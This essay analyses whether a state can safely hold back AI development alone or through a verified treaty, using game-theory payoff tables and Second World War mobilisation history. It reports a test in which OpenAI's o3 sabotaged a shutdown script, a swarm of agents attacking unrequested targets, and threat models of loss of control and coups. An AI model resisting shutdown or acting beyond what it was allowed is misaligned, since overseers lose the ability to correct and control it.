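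In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) complained that supporters of nuclear abolition, which had come back into fashion, had not worked through what would happen in a major war. He argued that what matters is how many weapons a government could produce and by when, rather than whether it "has" the bomb. This schedule is close to the measure of usable capacity after time *t* set out earlier. Switzerland, he wrote, didn't really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States had needed about five years to make its first two bombs, while India, which already had the expertise, might need only weeks. He expected a world without nuclear weapons to be one of "hair-trigger mobilization plans" in which every crisis would be a nuclear crisis.

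Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that the urge to strike first can be resisted. He thought Schelling overrated what a handful of bombs can do, since destroying cities has not usually won wars and small nuclear arsenals are not very good at defeating armies. He added that governments would weigh the costs before rearming, and that a disarmed world would have a system for punishing those that did. His point about costs is fair. His other reassurances are little help to a state holding back alone, because they assume that relations between the great powers have already improved enough for them to disarm together.

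The states Schelling described all start from zero, but a state that holds back alone faces a rival that is still developing AI and may already have a lead before conversion to military use begins. However, the advantage of being first is usually smaller than in Schelling's case. Planning supply convoys better than an enemy doesn't give an army the power to stop that enemy from catching up. Hacking is the worrying exception, because a state that is ahead might use its lead to sabotage the other side's data centres or their power supply.

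The restrained state's vulnerability depends partly on where its chips are. Fuhrmann observes that Israel could be confident of destroying all of Syria's important nuclear work in 2007 because that work was at a single site, whereas Brazil's facilities are spread across four of its states. A country that concentrates its compute on a few enormous campuses is closer to Syria's position. Openly attacking a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous, so an attacker seems more likely to be tempted by sabotage it could deny.

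### When the two arguments hold together

The argument about time depends on conversion being slow, at least for the rival, while the insurance argument depends on the restrained state converting quickly. If conversion takes equally long for everybody, a time of two years rather than a month makes the rival's industry less of a threat, but it also makes the restrained state's own industry less useful as insurance.

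These effects don't simply cancel out. Suppose that both states have 40 units of convertible capacity (civilian industry multiplied by the convertible share), equal standing forces, and the same conversion time. The rival starts to convert first. The restrained state needs three months to notice and make up its mind, and then converts at a steady rate too. The gap between them grows until the restrained state begins to move or the rival finishes, so for a delay no longer than the rival's conversion time:

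*largest gap = delay × rival's convertible capacity ÷ rival's conversion time*

With a conversion time of 24 months, that is 3 × 40 ÷ 24 = 5 units. The table also shows the results for quicker conversion and, separately, for a restrained state with twice as much capacity to convert.

| Conversion time for both states | Largest gap | Month when level, 40 units each | Month when level, restrained state has 80 |
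|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 5 units | 27 | 6 |
| 6 months | 20 units | 9 | 6 |
| 1 month | 40 units | 4 | 3.5 |

Between equal states, slow conversion produces a small gap that lasts two years, while fast conversion produces a much larger but shorter one. The restrained state could cover the small gap with five extra units of standing forces, but it would need 40 to cover the largest, as much as the rival's entire converted industry. Slow conversion therefore favours restraint on the whole, provided that the state has some forces in reserve and can survive a long, small disadvantage. If the converted capacity makes weapons that accumulate, and each unit of capacity makes one unit of weapons a month, the rival's stockpile ends up 120 units larger in every row of the equal case.

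Having more compute helps the restrained state to catch up. With 80 units it draws level in month 6 instead of month 27 when conversion takes two years. Converting twice as fast as the rival has exactly the same effect, because what counts is capacity divided by conversion time. If *r* is the restrained state's figure divided by the rival's, then for as long as the rival is still converting:

*month when level = delay × r ÷ (r − 1)*

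A state with three times its rival's compute that takes twice as long to convert it has an *r* of 1.5 and catches up in month 9. If it has only twice the compute and still takes twice as long, *r* is 1 and the extra compute doesn't help it until the rival has finished converting.

Neither advantage reduces the largest gap, because that gap opens while the restrained state is still deciding. Only a shorter delay or a slower rival can reduce it. The delay may depend on how fast the rival converts. If the restrained state always notices when the rival is an eighth of the way through conversion, and reacts at once, the largest gap is five units at any conversion speed.

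Both arguments therefore hold when the rival converts slowly enough for the initial gap to be tolerable and the restrained state has enough compute or speed to close it. The restrained state can rely on the rival's slowness only if the cause is peculiar to the rival, like the weak electrical industry that left Russia's army short of telephones in 1914. If conversion is slow because a military task needs years of testing or new ships, it will be slow for both states. Anyone who defends restraint by citing slow conversion should be able to say which kind of cause applies.

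A pause can also use up the advantage that makes it safe. If the restrained state freezes its computing capacity at 80 units while its rival's doubles from 40, the two become equal. With a conversion time of 24 months, the largest gap rises from 5 units to 10, and they draw level in the twenty-seventh month instead of the sixth.

A halt to training leaves the 80 units in place, but if the military task needs a better model than the state has, the state must train one before it can convert any of them. Three months of training would add three months to the delay. With a conversion time of six months, the largest gap would double from 20 units to 40, and the state would catch up in month 9 instead of month 6. If the old models can already do the task, the halt would add no delay.

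The restrained state could shorten its conversion time by writing and testing military software in advance and training officers to use it. It could do this while halting the training of AI models, but not while refusing to build military applications. The preparations would also bring back some of the nervousness Schelling described, because a rival might take them for the start of conversion and begin its own. The restrained state would then lose the head start it had worked to gain.

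## The view that restraint must be mutual and verified

Some people accept that a state that restrains its AI alone will lose ground, but think two rivals could safely hold back together if each could check on the other. Most people who discuss a pause want this kind, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Even Pause AI, which that blog calls the most extreme organisation of its type, asks primarily for an international treaty that China would also sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the computation anyone may use to train a model, tracks AI chips to enforce the cap, and leaves today's applications alone.

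### Two games

Whether such a treaty could hold depends on what each side expects to gain by breaking it. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. Each cell gives the state's own score first and its rival's second. "Holding back" here means halting the training of more capable models. Suppose first that the only danger in a race is losing it.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
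| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is better for the state whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a state certain that its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

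Now suppose that if one or both states race, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, such as an AI that nobody can control, in which each state loses 30 points. The expected loss for each state is 0.1 × 30 = 3 points, so both payoffs fall by 3 in every cell where at least one state races.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **State races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

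The state now prefers to hold back if its rival does, since 3 is better than 2, but it still prefers to race if the rival races. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

The danger changes the state's choice only when the rival is holding back, because then racing creates the whole risk. Once the rival is racing, dropping out does nothing to reduce the risk, so a state can fear a race and still refuse to drop out unilaterally. This assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If competition made both sides careless and raised the risk by more than 3.3 percentage points, holding back alone would be the better choice even with these scores.

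Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt also depends on the size of the risk. Racing alone brings 2 points more than mutual restraint before the catastrophe is counted, so the game becomes a stag hunt only if the risk exceeds 2 ÷ 30, or about 6.7%. An official who put the risk at 3% would therefore disagree with one who put it at 10% about whether a treaty could work, even if they agreed about everything else.

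### How sure a state has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the rival complies. In the stag hunt, the state can expect:

*holding back: 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3*

*racing: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2*

Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. For any stag hunt:

*threshold = cost of being cheated ÷ (cost of being cheated + gain from keeping faith)*

When its rival races, the state gets −3 by holding back and −2 by racing, so its loss from being cheated is −2 − (−3) = 1. When its rival holds back, the state gets 3 by also holding back and 2 by racing, so its gain from also holding back is 3 − 2 = 1.

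A cheated state loses more when conversion is fast. In the earlier example, two states each have 40 units of convertible capacity, and one starts converting three months after the other. Suppose the cheated state loses one point for every 5 units of the largest gap in converted capacity between them.

| Conversion time | Largest gap | Cost of being cheated | Compliance must be likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
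| 24 months | 5 units | 1 | 50% |
| 6 months | 20 units | 4 | 80% |
| 1 month | 40 units | 8 | 89% |

These figures may overstate the treaty's stability, because they hold the cheater's score fixed at 2. If the cheater gains whatever its victim loses, then at a conversion time of six months its score rises to 5, which is more than the 3 it gets for complying. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma again, and a state does better by cheating even if it is certain the other will comply. The risk of catastrophe would have to exceed about 17% to restore the stag hunt.

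Inspection by satellite, chip tracking or visits can give the state grounds for a higher *p* and shorten the delay before it responds. If conversion takes six months, a state that noticed and responded within about three weeks would face a gap of only 5 units, and the threshold would fall back to 50%. If conversion takes one month, the state would have to respond within about four days for the same result, which would be hard for any government.

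A leader might also lose less than these sums suggest, because its pause could slow a rival that copies its models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the same point about rivals that steal algorithms, and suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and then try to expand it into international coordination.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. A month later, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that the usual reasons for a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) are also reasons to avoid one. ASI means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They borrow two assumptions from those who want to race: that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage,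 and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Without defending either assumption, they identify three dangers that follow if both are true.

One risk of racing is war. An AI that could defeat a nuclear power would have to overcome its nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the work was finished. The racing state has no good way to avoid this risk. It can't rely on the rival failing to understand the stakes, because such a rival wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to outrun it. A project of that size would also be hard to hide. A rival might hold off if it expected to win, but it would then have to be so close behind that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Successful spying by the rival would erase the lead, while unsuccessful spying would make an attack more tempting.

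Another danger is loss of control. ASI gives a decisive advantage only if it improves too fast for others to catch up. At that speed, a method of control that worked on one version may fail on the next before anyone has a replacement. The last danger is a coup, which would become far easier because the few people in charge of an AI that could overpower foreign armies could also use it at home.

This is a good reply to Bessent. If the loser of the race has "no day after tomorrow", the winner must have built the kind of system Katzke and Futerman describe. It is a weaker reply to Johnson, who fears losing an edge. An ordinary military advantage gives a rival much less reason to bomb a data centre, and it doesn't require runaway progress. The shared danger could then be too small to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so rivals may find it harder to agree on limits for moderately powerful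 AI than for the most powerful kind. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because AI's civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable, and put their hopes in a treaty limited to ASI.

They also argue that checks on such a treaty need not be close to perfect. In their payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, cheating 2, mutual racing 1 and being cheated 0. (This reads the first score in each cell as the column player's. If it were the row player's, as is usual, restraint would be best whatever the rival did.) The threshold for restraint is then 1 ÷ (1 + 8), or about 11% confidence that the rival will also restrain itself. They say the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing grows, but this leaves out how bad it is to be cheated. If being cheated scored −31 instead of 0, the threshold would be 32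 ÷ (32 + 8), or 80%. A state might well score it that low if its rival would gain a decisive military advantage.

### Amodei's condition

In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), but he did not support a pause by the United States alone. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had started to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that companies in democracies then agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while taking the problem of verification seriously. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something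 going seriously wrong.

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He announced in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the whole American industry had waited six weeks and China had not, the delay would have used up 12% to 23% of that lead. Amodei's position therefore allows a little one-sided restraint, if the lead is large enough to absorb it.

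On 6 December, Anthropic's CEO wrote on X that the American industry should not pause unilaterally, but could do so as part of a global move that included China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low", "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reported that the global pause would also have to be verifiable. This position conflicts less with his November essay than it seems to, because his fear that authoritarian states would get there first doesn't apply if they stop too. His other objection, that a pause would postpone AI's benefits, still applies.

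Amodei thought a slowdown without a formal pause was more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies and restrict exports to China, and he hoped Beijing would limit its own AI because the technology threatened the Communist Party.

Amodei's support for export controls may make a treaty harder to reach. In September he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry denounced the essay within days. The stag hunt above treats the two sides as equals, but a pause that froze the present gap would leave China behind. If that took more than one point off China's score for mutual restraint, China would do better by cheating. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any deal that puts it permanently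 in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. That threat lowers China's expected gain from racing, but the deal still has to offer China more than cheating would.

### Would Beijing cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it "intends to cheat". The article was published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They say that American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China obeyed it. They also argue that China gains if everyone else slows down, because it is behind in models and chips. They put the likelihood that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They want the United States to deny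 China chips and go as quickly as possible instead.

If they are right about that probability, a state should not hold back in any stag hunt, because restraint always requires a probability above zero. Their evidence is China's record on trade agreements, Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, and Soviet breaches of arms control treaties. The trade record suggests that China's government breaks rules when it gains from doing so and the penalties are small. It is weaker evidence of how that government would treat a rule whose collapse would restart a dangerous race. China also has a reason to comply because it is behind the United States. It would benefit from an American slowdown and could lose that benefit if the Americans caught it cheating and sped up again.

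The Treaty of Versailles is the more troubling example because, as Dodge and Hochberg point out, other governments knew Germany was violating it and imposed no consequences that would have stopped the violations. Early detection reduces the harm cheating does to a government only if that government is willing to act on it.

Dodge and Hochberg also think verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign. (They say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument.) That is a strong objection to a ban on military applications. A cap on training is easier to defend, since inspectors would look at large data centres and wouldn't need to know how the finished model was used. Dodge and Hochberg reply that computing time can't be inspected either. Yet their policy requires governments to track chips well enough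 to keep them out of China, and they admit that smugglers and cloud customers evade the present controls. Those leaks would weaken a treaty too, so better tracking would help both a treaty and the policy they propose.

Amodei's "very low" odds concern whether China would join an agreement at all, not whether it would cheat afterward. If neither side has to stop until inspectors are in place, a failed negotiation wastes little more than the time spent on it.

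### Survival

Dodge and Hochberg object more broadly that states value some interests enough to go to war over them, and will undermine any rule that stops them from pursuing those interests. A government that believes its survival depends on AI won't rely on a treaty to survive.

Katzke and Futerman accept that governments put survival first, and give an example in which this leads to a race. An American government is about to build ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI instead, and it considers domination by China as bad as loss of control. It goes ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. A government that thinks like this wants only to minimise its chance of disaster, so:

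*threshold = 1 − chance that racing ends in disaster*

If the government sees a 10% chance that racing would destroy it, it must be more than 90% sure that China will comply to justify restraint, far above the 11% implied by the payoff table in the same paper. If adding the risks of war and a coup raised its estimate to 40%, it would need to be only 60% sure. Concern for survival can therefore justify restraint, but only to the extent that the government thinks racing might destroy it.

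Dodge and Hochberg give some evidence that it might. They cite tests by Palisade Research, which studies AI risks. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still bypassed the script in 7 of 100 runs. Dodge and Hochberg say such systems are developing "a mind of their own", but they don't count this danger as a drawback of going as quickly as possible.

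More evidence of this kind would make a treaty more attractive only if both governments took it seriously. If just one government came to fear the race, it would be playing a stag hunt while its rival was still in a prisoner's dilemma. The rival would cheat, so the frightened government would do better to keep racing.

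## How fast whole economies turned to war production, 1938 to 1944

Each of the three views assumes something about how quickly a large civilian economy can be turned into military strength. The best evidence comes from the Second World War, the last time great powers mobilised for a long war against each other. American munitions output, the example people usually cite, took about three years to get close to its peak.

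### Five war economies

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998) compares the share of national output that each main power spent on the war. The table gives the percentages for five of these powers.

| Country | Preparation under way by | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Munitions output peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | early 1930s | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 | 1944 |
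| Britain | 1935 | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 | 1943–44 |
| Germany | 1936 | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | about 75 | 1944 |
| Japan | 1937 | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 | 1944 |
| United States | 1940 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 | 1944 |

The peak years come from estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, a wartime American planning official, reported in an earlier paper, *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988). The starting dates are less exact because every country rearmed gradually. The Soviet percentages use constant prices because weapons became much cheaper there relative to food. Harrison has corrected a spreadsheet error that overstated Soviet output, and the calculations below use his corrected figures.

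Five of the six countries converted at fairly similar speeds once they started. In its fastest two years, the Soviet Union shifted 44% of national output from civilian to military use, Japan 43%, Britain 38%, the United States about 31% and Germany 29%. Italy shifted only 15%. The timing varied more than the speed. Germany and Britain made their biggest shift between 1939 and 1941, and Japan between 1942 and 1944, when it was already losing.

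Harrison thinks how far a country mobilised depended mainly on whether its economy could keep working under stress. Historians once credited central planning or closeness to the fighting, but he rejects both explanations. Japan had a highly centralised economy and mobilised late, and Italy's effort stagnated even after the Allies had landed there. Britain depended on imported food and fuel, but it was rich and well administered enough to ration them and grow more food at home. China's economy was larger than that of the whole Japanese empire in 1938, yet it disintegrated under attack. A country's total output, or its total number of chips, would not show this difference in resilience.

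### Spending and weapons

A government can commit much of its economy to war without getting many more weapons. Germany raised the military share of its economy from 40% to 52% between 1940 and 1941, but on Goldsmith's estimates it produced the same amount of combat munitions in both years. From 1941 to 1944 its military spending rose by about half, while munitions output nearly tripled.

In his 1988 paper Harrison attributed Germany's slow start partly to divided Nazi authorities, who had failed to mobilise reserves in the civilian economy. By 1998 he had changed his mind, as the evidence then suggested that German civilians had given up a great deal early in the war and that the waste was inside the arms industry. German firms relied on craftsmen who kept improving the product, and began to switch to mass production only in 1942 and 1943. Germany also spent heavily on military pay. In 1941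 it spent 0.8 marks on munitions for every mark of pay, whereas Britain spent £3.40 for every pound.

This matters for the "fraction converted" term in the earlier formula. If a government takes over a civilian industry but uses it badly, little of that industry becomes military capacity.

The Soviet Union had given many civilian factories defence orders in peacetime so that they could convert at once in a war. When Germany invaded in June 1941, people began converting plants without waiting for instructions from Moscow. But the economy had no slack, and the invasion cut output by a third between 1940 and 1942. The military share of output also rose to 61%, so what remained for everything else fell by roughly two-thirds. By the end of 1941, shortages of steel, coal, electricity, transport and food for workers threatened the arms factories themselves. Only part of an economy can therefore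 convert to war production, because converted plants still need supplies from unconverted ones.

### The American eighteen months

American planners in the 1930s assumed that mobilising industry would take about 18 months. It took several years, according to Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. Goldsmith's figures give an idea of the curve. As a percentage of its 1944 level, American output of combat munitions was:

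| 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11% | 48% | 90% | 100% |

How wrong the planners were depends on the starting date. In June 1940, as France was falling, the Army adopted a programme to build factories that could equip four million men by October 1941, but output for 1941 as a whole was only about a tenth of its eventual peak. By the middle of 1943, 18 months after Pearl Harbor in December 1941, output had reached about nine-tenths of the peak. Counting from Pearl Harbor makes the planners look much more accurate than they were, because the War Department had already finished 57% of its new plant construction when Japan attacked.

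Much of the delay came from building new munitions plants. A shell-loading plant took nine months to build on average. The Army paid for more than 60 munitions plants and hired commercial firms to run them. Quaker Oats, which sold porridge, and Procter and Gamble, which sold soap, ran plants that filled bombs and shells. The firms supplied experienced factory managers and workers.

The US government could have concentrated on getting more out of existing plants, as Germany and Japan did at first. That would have produced more weapons in 1941 and fewer in 1944. Hacker points out that by choosing to build new plants, the government in effect also chose its military strategy, because American forces could not fight at full capacity until late 1943.

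Peacetime planning saved some time. Over 90% of the Army's ordnance contracts went to firms it had surveyed between the wars. Army officials later estimated that studies of how particular factories would make particular weapons had saved at least three months. The gunmaker Winchester thought a small trial order for the M1 rifle had saved it a year. Both estimates come from people with a stake in the answer, but a few months to a year seems plausible for a product the Army had already chosen and drawn up.

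The planners did much worse at estimating how much they would need. They thought equipping an army of four million for two years would take 25,000 tons of copper, when the real figure was almost ten million tons. Copper shortages later left many new munitions plants running well below capacity. The planners had also expected a single "M-Day" on which the government would take control of the economy, which President Roosevelt considered politically impossible. Gropman notes in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996) that Washington set up its first mobilisation board in August 1939 and its final supervisory agency only in May 1943. He thinks a more efficient effort might have ended the war sooner.

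The United States could do all this because two oceans protected its factories and other countries were doing most of the fighting. British and French orders had also given American industry an early start. In 1938 the Allies ordered five times as many American aircraft as the American government did. The United States eventually gave its allies equipment that could have supplied 101 American divisions, but those allies were wearing down the German army while American plants were still under construction.

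France had no such protection. In the spring of 1940 an American senator complained that the Army wanted 18 or 24 months to get ready when "we are living in a period of wars being settled in 30 days". France fell within weeks. Its economy had been about half the size of Germany's, and the occupying Germans extracted between 30% and 40% of its wartime output. If a state converts too late, its enemy may capture its civilian industry and use it.

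### How much was convertible

Early in 1942 the American government's Office for Emergency Management published *Conversion*, a booklet meant to rally the public. It cites an unnamed study which found that the machines and workers that had produced $20 billion worth of goods in 1941 could be turned to war production. Together with the special plants already built or under construction, they would bring the country close to its goal of $40 billion of war production in 1942.

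National income was then nearly $100 billion, so the convertible part was perhaps a fifth of the economy. The share may have been smaller, because the value of goods usually includes materials bought from other firms, which national income does not count twice. The estimate suggests that a country can turn only part of its economy to war production. It does not include how long conversion would take, though the booklet warns that it could not happen overnight. Workers who had made $20 billion worth of typewriters and stoves would also not necessarily make $20 billion worth of guns.

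Britain had already tried converting existing factories. The American economist Charles Hitch, who advised the United States mission in London, described the results to trade-magazine editors in a talk printed in the War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942). Until the summer of 1940, Britain had relied mainly on new factories. Then its army escaped from Dunkirk, and the government wanted far more aircraft and tanks than those factories could make. It turned to conversion because there was no time to build more, builders and materials were scarce, and large new plants were easy targets for bombers.

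The government gave the big arms firms more orders than they could fill, with delivery dates they could not meet alone, and left them to find help without a detailed government plan. Rolls-Royce sent agents around the country in cars loaded with parts and drawings. Tens of thousands of firms took on contracts or subcontracts, and the government paid inexperienced ones more for the same product. Hitch admitted that the method wasted some capacity and transport, but thought a comprehensive government scheme might have delayed production disastrously.

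His examples show that the word "converted" can be misleading. A company that made eyelets for shoes switched to aircraft rivets with almost no new equipment. A stove company switched to grenades, land mines and shells, and used almost nothing from its old business except the floor space and the management. Both plants would count as converted, but the second was closer to a new factory in an old building. Sir Clive Baillieu, head of Britain's raw materials mission, gave figures at the conference that can mislead in the same way, because they don't show how much of the old equipment was reused. He said that by the summer of 1941 war work made up 48% of production in the pots-and-pans industry, 73% in toys and 89% in machinery.

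Hitch reported that most British officials thought their country had converted "too little and too late", and had wasted labour and materials on new factories when existing ones had spare capacity. British munitions output did rise by 86% between 1940 and 1941, although some of the increase must have come from new plants begun before Dunkirk. The conference was also meant to persuade American industry to convert, so its organisers were unlikely to choose a speaker who preferred new factories. His advice best suited a country in Britain's position. The United States was safe from bombing and could wait for new plants, and it had little choice but to build them to make explosives.

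### Did conversion make factories less productive?

Economists disagree about what happened to productivity during the mobilisation. In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), Alexander Field argues that mobilisation lowered productivity in American manufacturing. He compares the whole sector's output with the labour and capital that went into it. Firms had switched from products they knew well to ones they had never made, and Hacker, citing Field, notes that output suffered while workers learned.

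Ethan Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2024), which covers only aircraft plants, compares plants under different degrees of pressure to produce more than they comfortably could. It finds that those closest to the limits of their capacity learned faster. A plant that can't get more machines or workers has to find better ways of using the ones it has.

These findings can both be true. A factory might have a productivity of 100 when it makes refrigerators, drop to 60 when it converts to aircraft parts, and then improve by 15% a year because the Air Force urgently needs parts. A second factory that makes the same change but has fewer orders might improve by 5% a year.

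| Years after conversion | Factory under pressure | Factory with fewer orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 69 | 63 |
| 2 | 79 | 66 |
| 3 | 91 | 69 |

The factory under pressure learns faster, as Ilzetzki would expect, but after three years both factories are still less productive than they were in peacetime, as Field would expect. The two accounts are compatible because fast learning in aircraft plants does not prove that mobilisation raised productivity across manufacturing.

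Hacker has evidence consistent with both Field's result and Ilzetzki's. Better methods cut the time needed to make a 20-millimetre anti-aircraft gun from 132 hours to 35. But many munitions plants built early in the war never ran long enough to become fully efficient, and some had to cut production only months after opening. Field's result is probably the better guide to what a country gets from the first year or two of conversion, and Ilzetzki's to how quickly it can improve on that if orders continue. We can't infer much from either about plants outside manufacturing, where changing the product may not mean changing the machines.

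### Size, preparation and time

The contest between the United States and Germany allows a rough estimate of how much each factor mattered. American military spending relative to Germany's is the product of two ratios:

*ratio of military spending = ratio of national output × ratio of military shares*

| Year | Output, US ÷ Germany | Military share, US ÷ Germany | Military spending, US ÷ Germany |
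|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2.3 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 1940 | 2.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1941 | 2.7 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| 1942 | 3.0 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| 1943 | 3.3 | 0.60 | 2.0 |

In 1940 Germany spent about eight times as much on its military as the United States did, from an economy less than half as large. By 1943 the United States was spending twice as much as Germany. Between those years the ratio of American to German output rose by only about a third, while the ratio of the shares of output they spent on the military rose twelvefold. Germany's early lead therefore came almost entirely from having started first. Even in 1943 the United States was devoting a smaller share of its output to the war than Germany was, so its later lead came from the size of its economy.

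The size of the American economy also let Americans arm without giving up much of what they already had. The country still had five million unemployed at the end of 1941, and between 1940 and 1943 the increase in total output was about four-fifths as large as the increase in military spending. The Soviet Union had full employment before the war, so it had to give up much of what it already had in order to arm.

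Preparation mattered most between countries of similar size. Soviet and German output were about equal in 1938, and Harrison judges that Germany would have won if it had mobilised 60% of its economy and the Soviet Union only 30%. The Allied advantage over Japan and Italy was so large that how hard those two countries mobilised hardly mattered. If two AI rivals have roughly equal computing capacity, the war on the eastern front is a better comparison than America's war.

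Time is harder to quantify, because other countries gave the United States most of the time it had to mobilize. If it had started a year later and followed the same path, its military spending would have passed Germany's in 1943 instead of 1942. That delay would have been tolerable only if Britain and the Soviet Union had held out for the extra year with less American help. Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, told the editors in February 1942 that a weapon made then was worth ten made in 1943.

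The American record offers some encouragement to a state considering holding back alone, because the United States had barely begun to arm and still overtook a rival with at least four years' start. But its economy was two to three times as large as its rival's, no enemy could bomb its factories, and its allies kept fighting in the meantime. A state with none of these advantages would have to make up the difference by preparing in advance, and the preparation Hacker describes saved months, or at best a year.

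## How far American car plants could be converted

The American car industry looked better placed than any other civilian industry to turn quickly to war production. In 1938 it made about 2.5 million cars, compared with 1.5 million in the rest of the world, and by 1940 it employed more than half a million people. Wanek chose it for his study partly because it went from purely commercial to almost purely military work in about three years.

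People who knew the industry well disagreed about how much of it could be converted. Wanek reports that early estimates ran from 15% to 50% of plant capacity, with the carmakers' own at the low end. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, gives a wider range of 10% to 60%. The car companies said that only 10% or 15% of their machine tools (the machines that cut, drill and grind metal parts) could make munitions, while machine-tool builders and labour leaders said 50%. At 60%, a country could eventually get six times as much military capacity from the same factories as at 10%.

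### Reuther's 500 planes a day

Walter Reuther, a former toolmaker who ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers, made the best-known case for the high figure. In December 1940 he proposed that carmakers use idle machines to build 500 fighter planes a day after six months of preparation. By comparison, all of American industry made about 260 military planes a day in 1944, its peak year, though many of those were far heavier than a fighter.

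Reuther's argument, set out in *Reuther Plan; FDR Library and National Archives Files* (Reuther, 1940), depended on the car business being seasonal. Factories worked at 80% or 90% of capacity for a few months each year, then slowed down or closed. He calculated that the industry used about half of its capacity over a whole year. Chevrolet's engine plant at Flint, Michigan, made 380 engines an hour at the height of the 1937 season, but only 282 at the height of the 1940 season, when one of its four lines was idle.

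Reuther argued that carmakers could free much of this machinery without making fewer cars if they spread production evenly over the year. If they also delayed their new models for six months, 12,000 to 15,000 skilled workers could make the dies and fixtures needed to adapt the machines to aircraft parts. A board of nine, with three members each from government, management and labour, would divide the parts among the plants. The existing aircraft companies would keep building bombers.

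Reuther wanted to use old plants mainly to save time, because he expected new ones to take at least 18 months to start production. In his radio address *More Airplanes for Defense*, Reuther (1940) called waiting for new plants "snail's pace production in the age of lightning war".

Within two weeks, unnamed defence experts had told the Associated Press that the plan was impractical. According to the Auckland Star's *Plan Too Ambitious?* (1941), they said there were too few machine tools and too little aluminium, and that many car plants already had other defence work. Reuther's union collected further objections in January. A typical car engine produced about 100 horsepower, while a combat aircraft needed well over 1,000 from an engine that had to be kept light. Carmakers' forging hammers struck a 12,000-pound blow, but aircraft engine parts needed 40,000.

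*Business Week* made a more damaging point, which the union also recorded, that machining took up only a small part of the hours that went into a plane. Much of the rest was assembly by workers with small tools, so idle machinery would not help much. The magazine calculated that building 500 planes a day would take over 800,000 workers, about twice as many as the car industry employed. The union's researchers put the labour in a car at more than 1,000 hours in 1904 and 189 in 1940. Mass production might have cut the labour in aircraft as much, but in cars the fall had taken decades.

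*The Army Air Forces in World War II* identifies the focus on fighters as the chief weakness of Reuther's plan. By the autumn of 1940 the air forces were short of bombers, while the country had or could easily get enough capacity for fighters. Reuther said his plan could also produce bombers in smaller numbers. The plan also depended on a fixed design, and fighter designs changed so quickly that freezing a 1940 model might have been disastrous.

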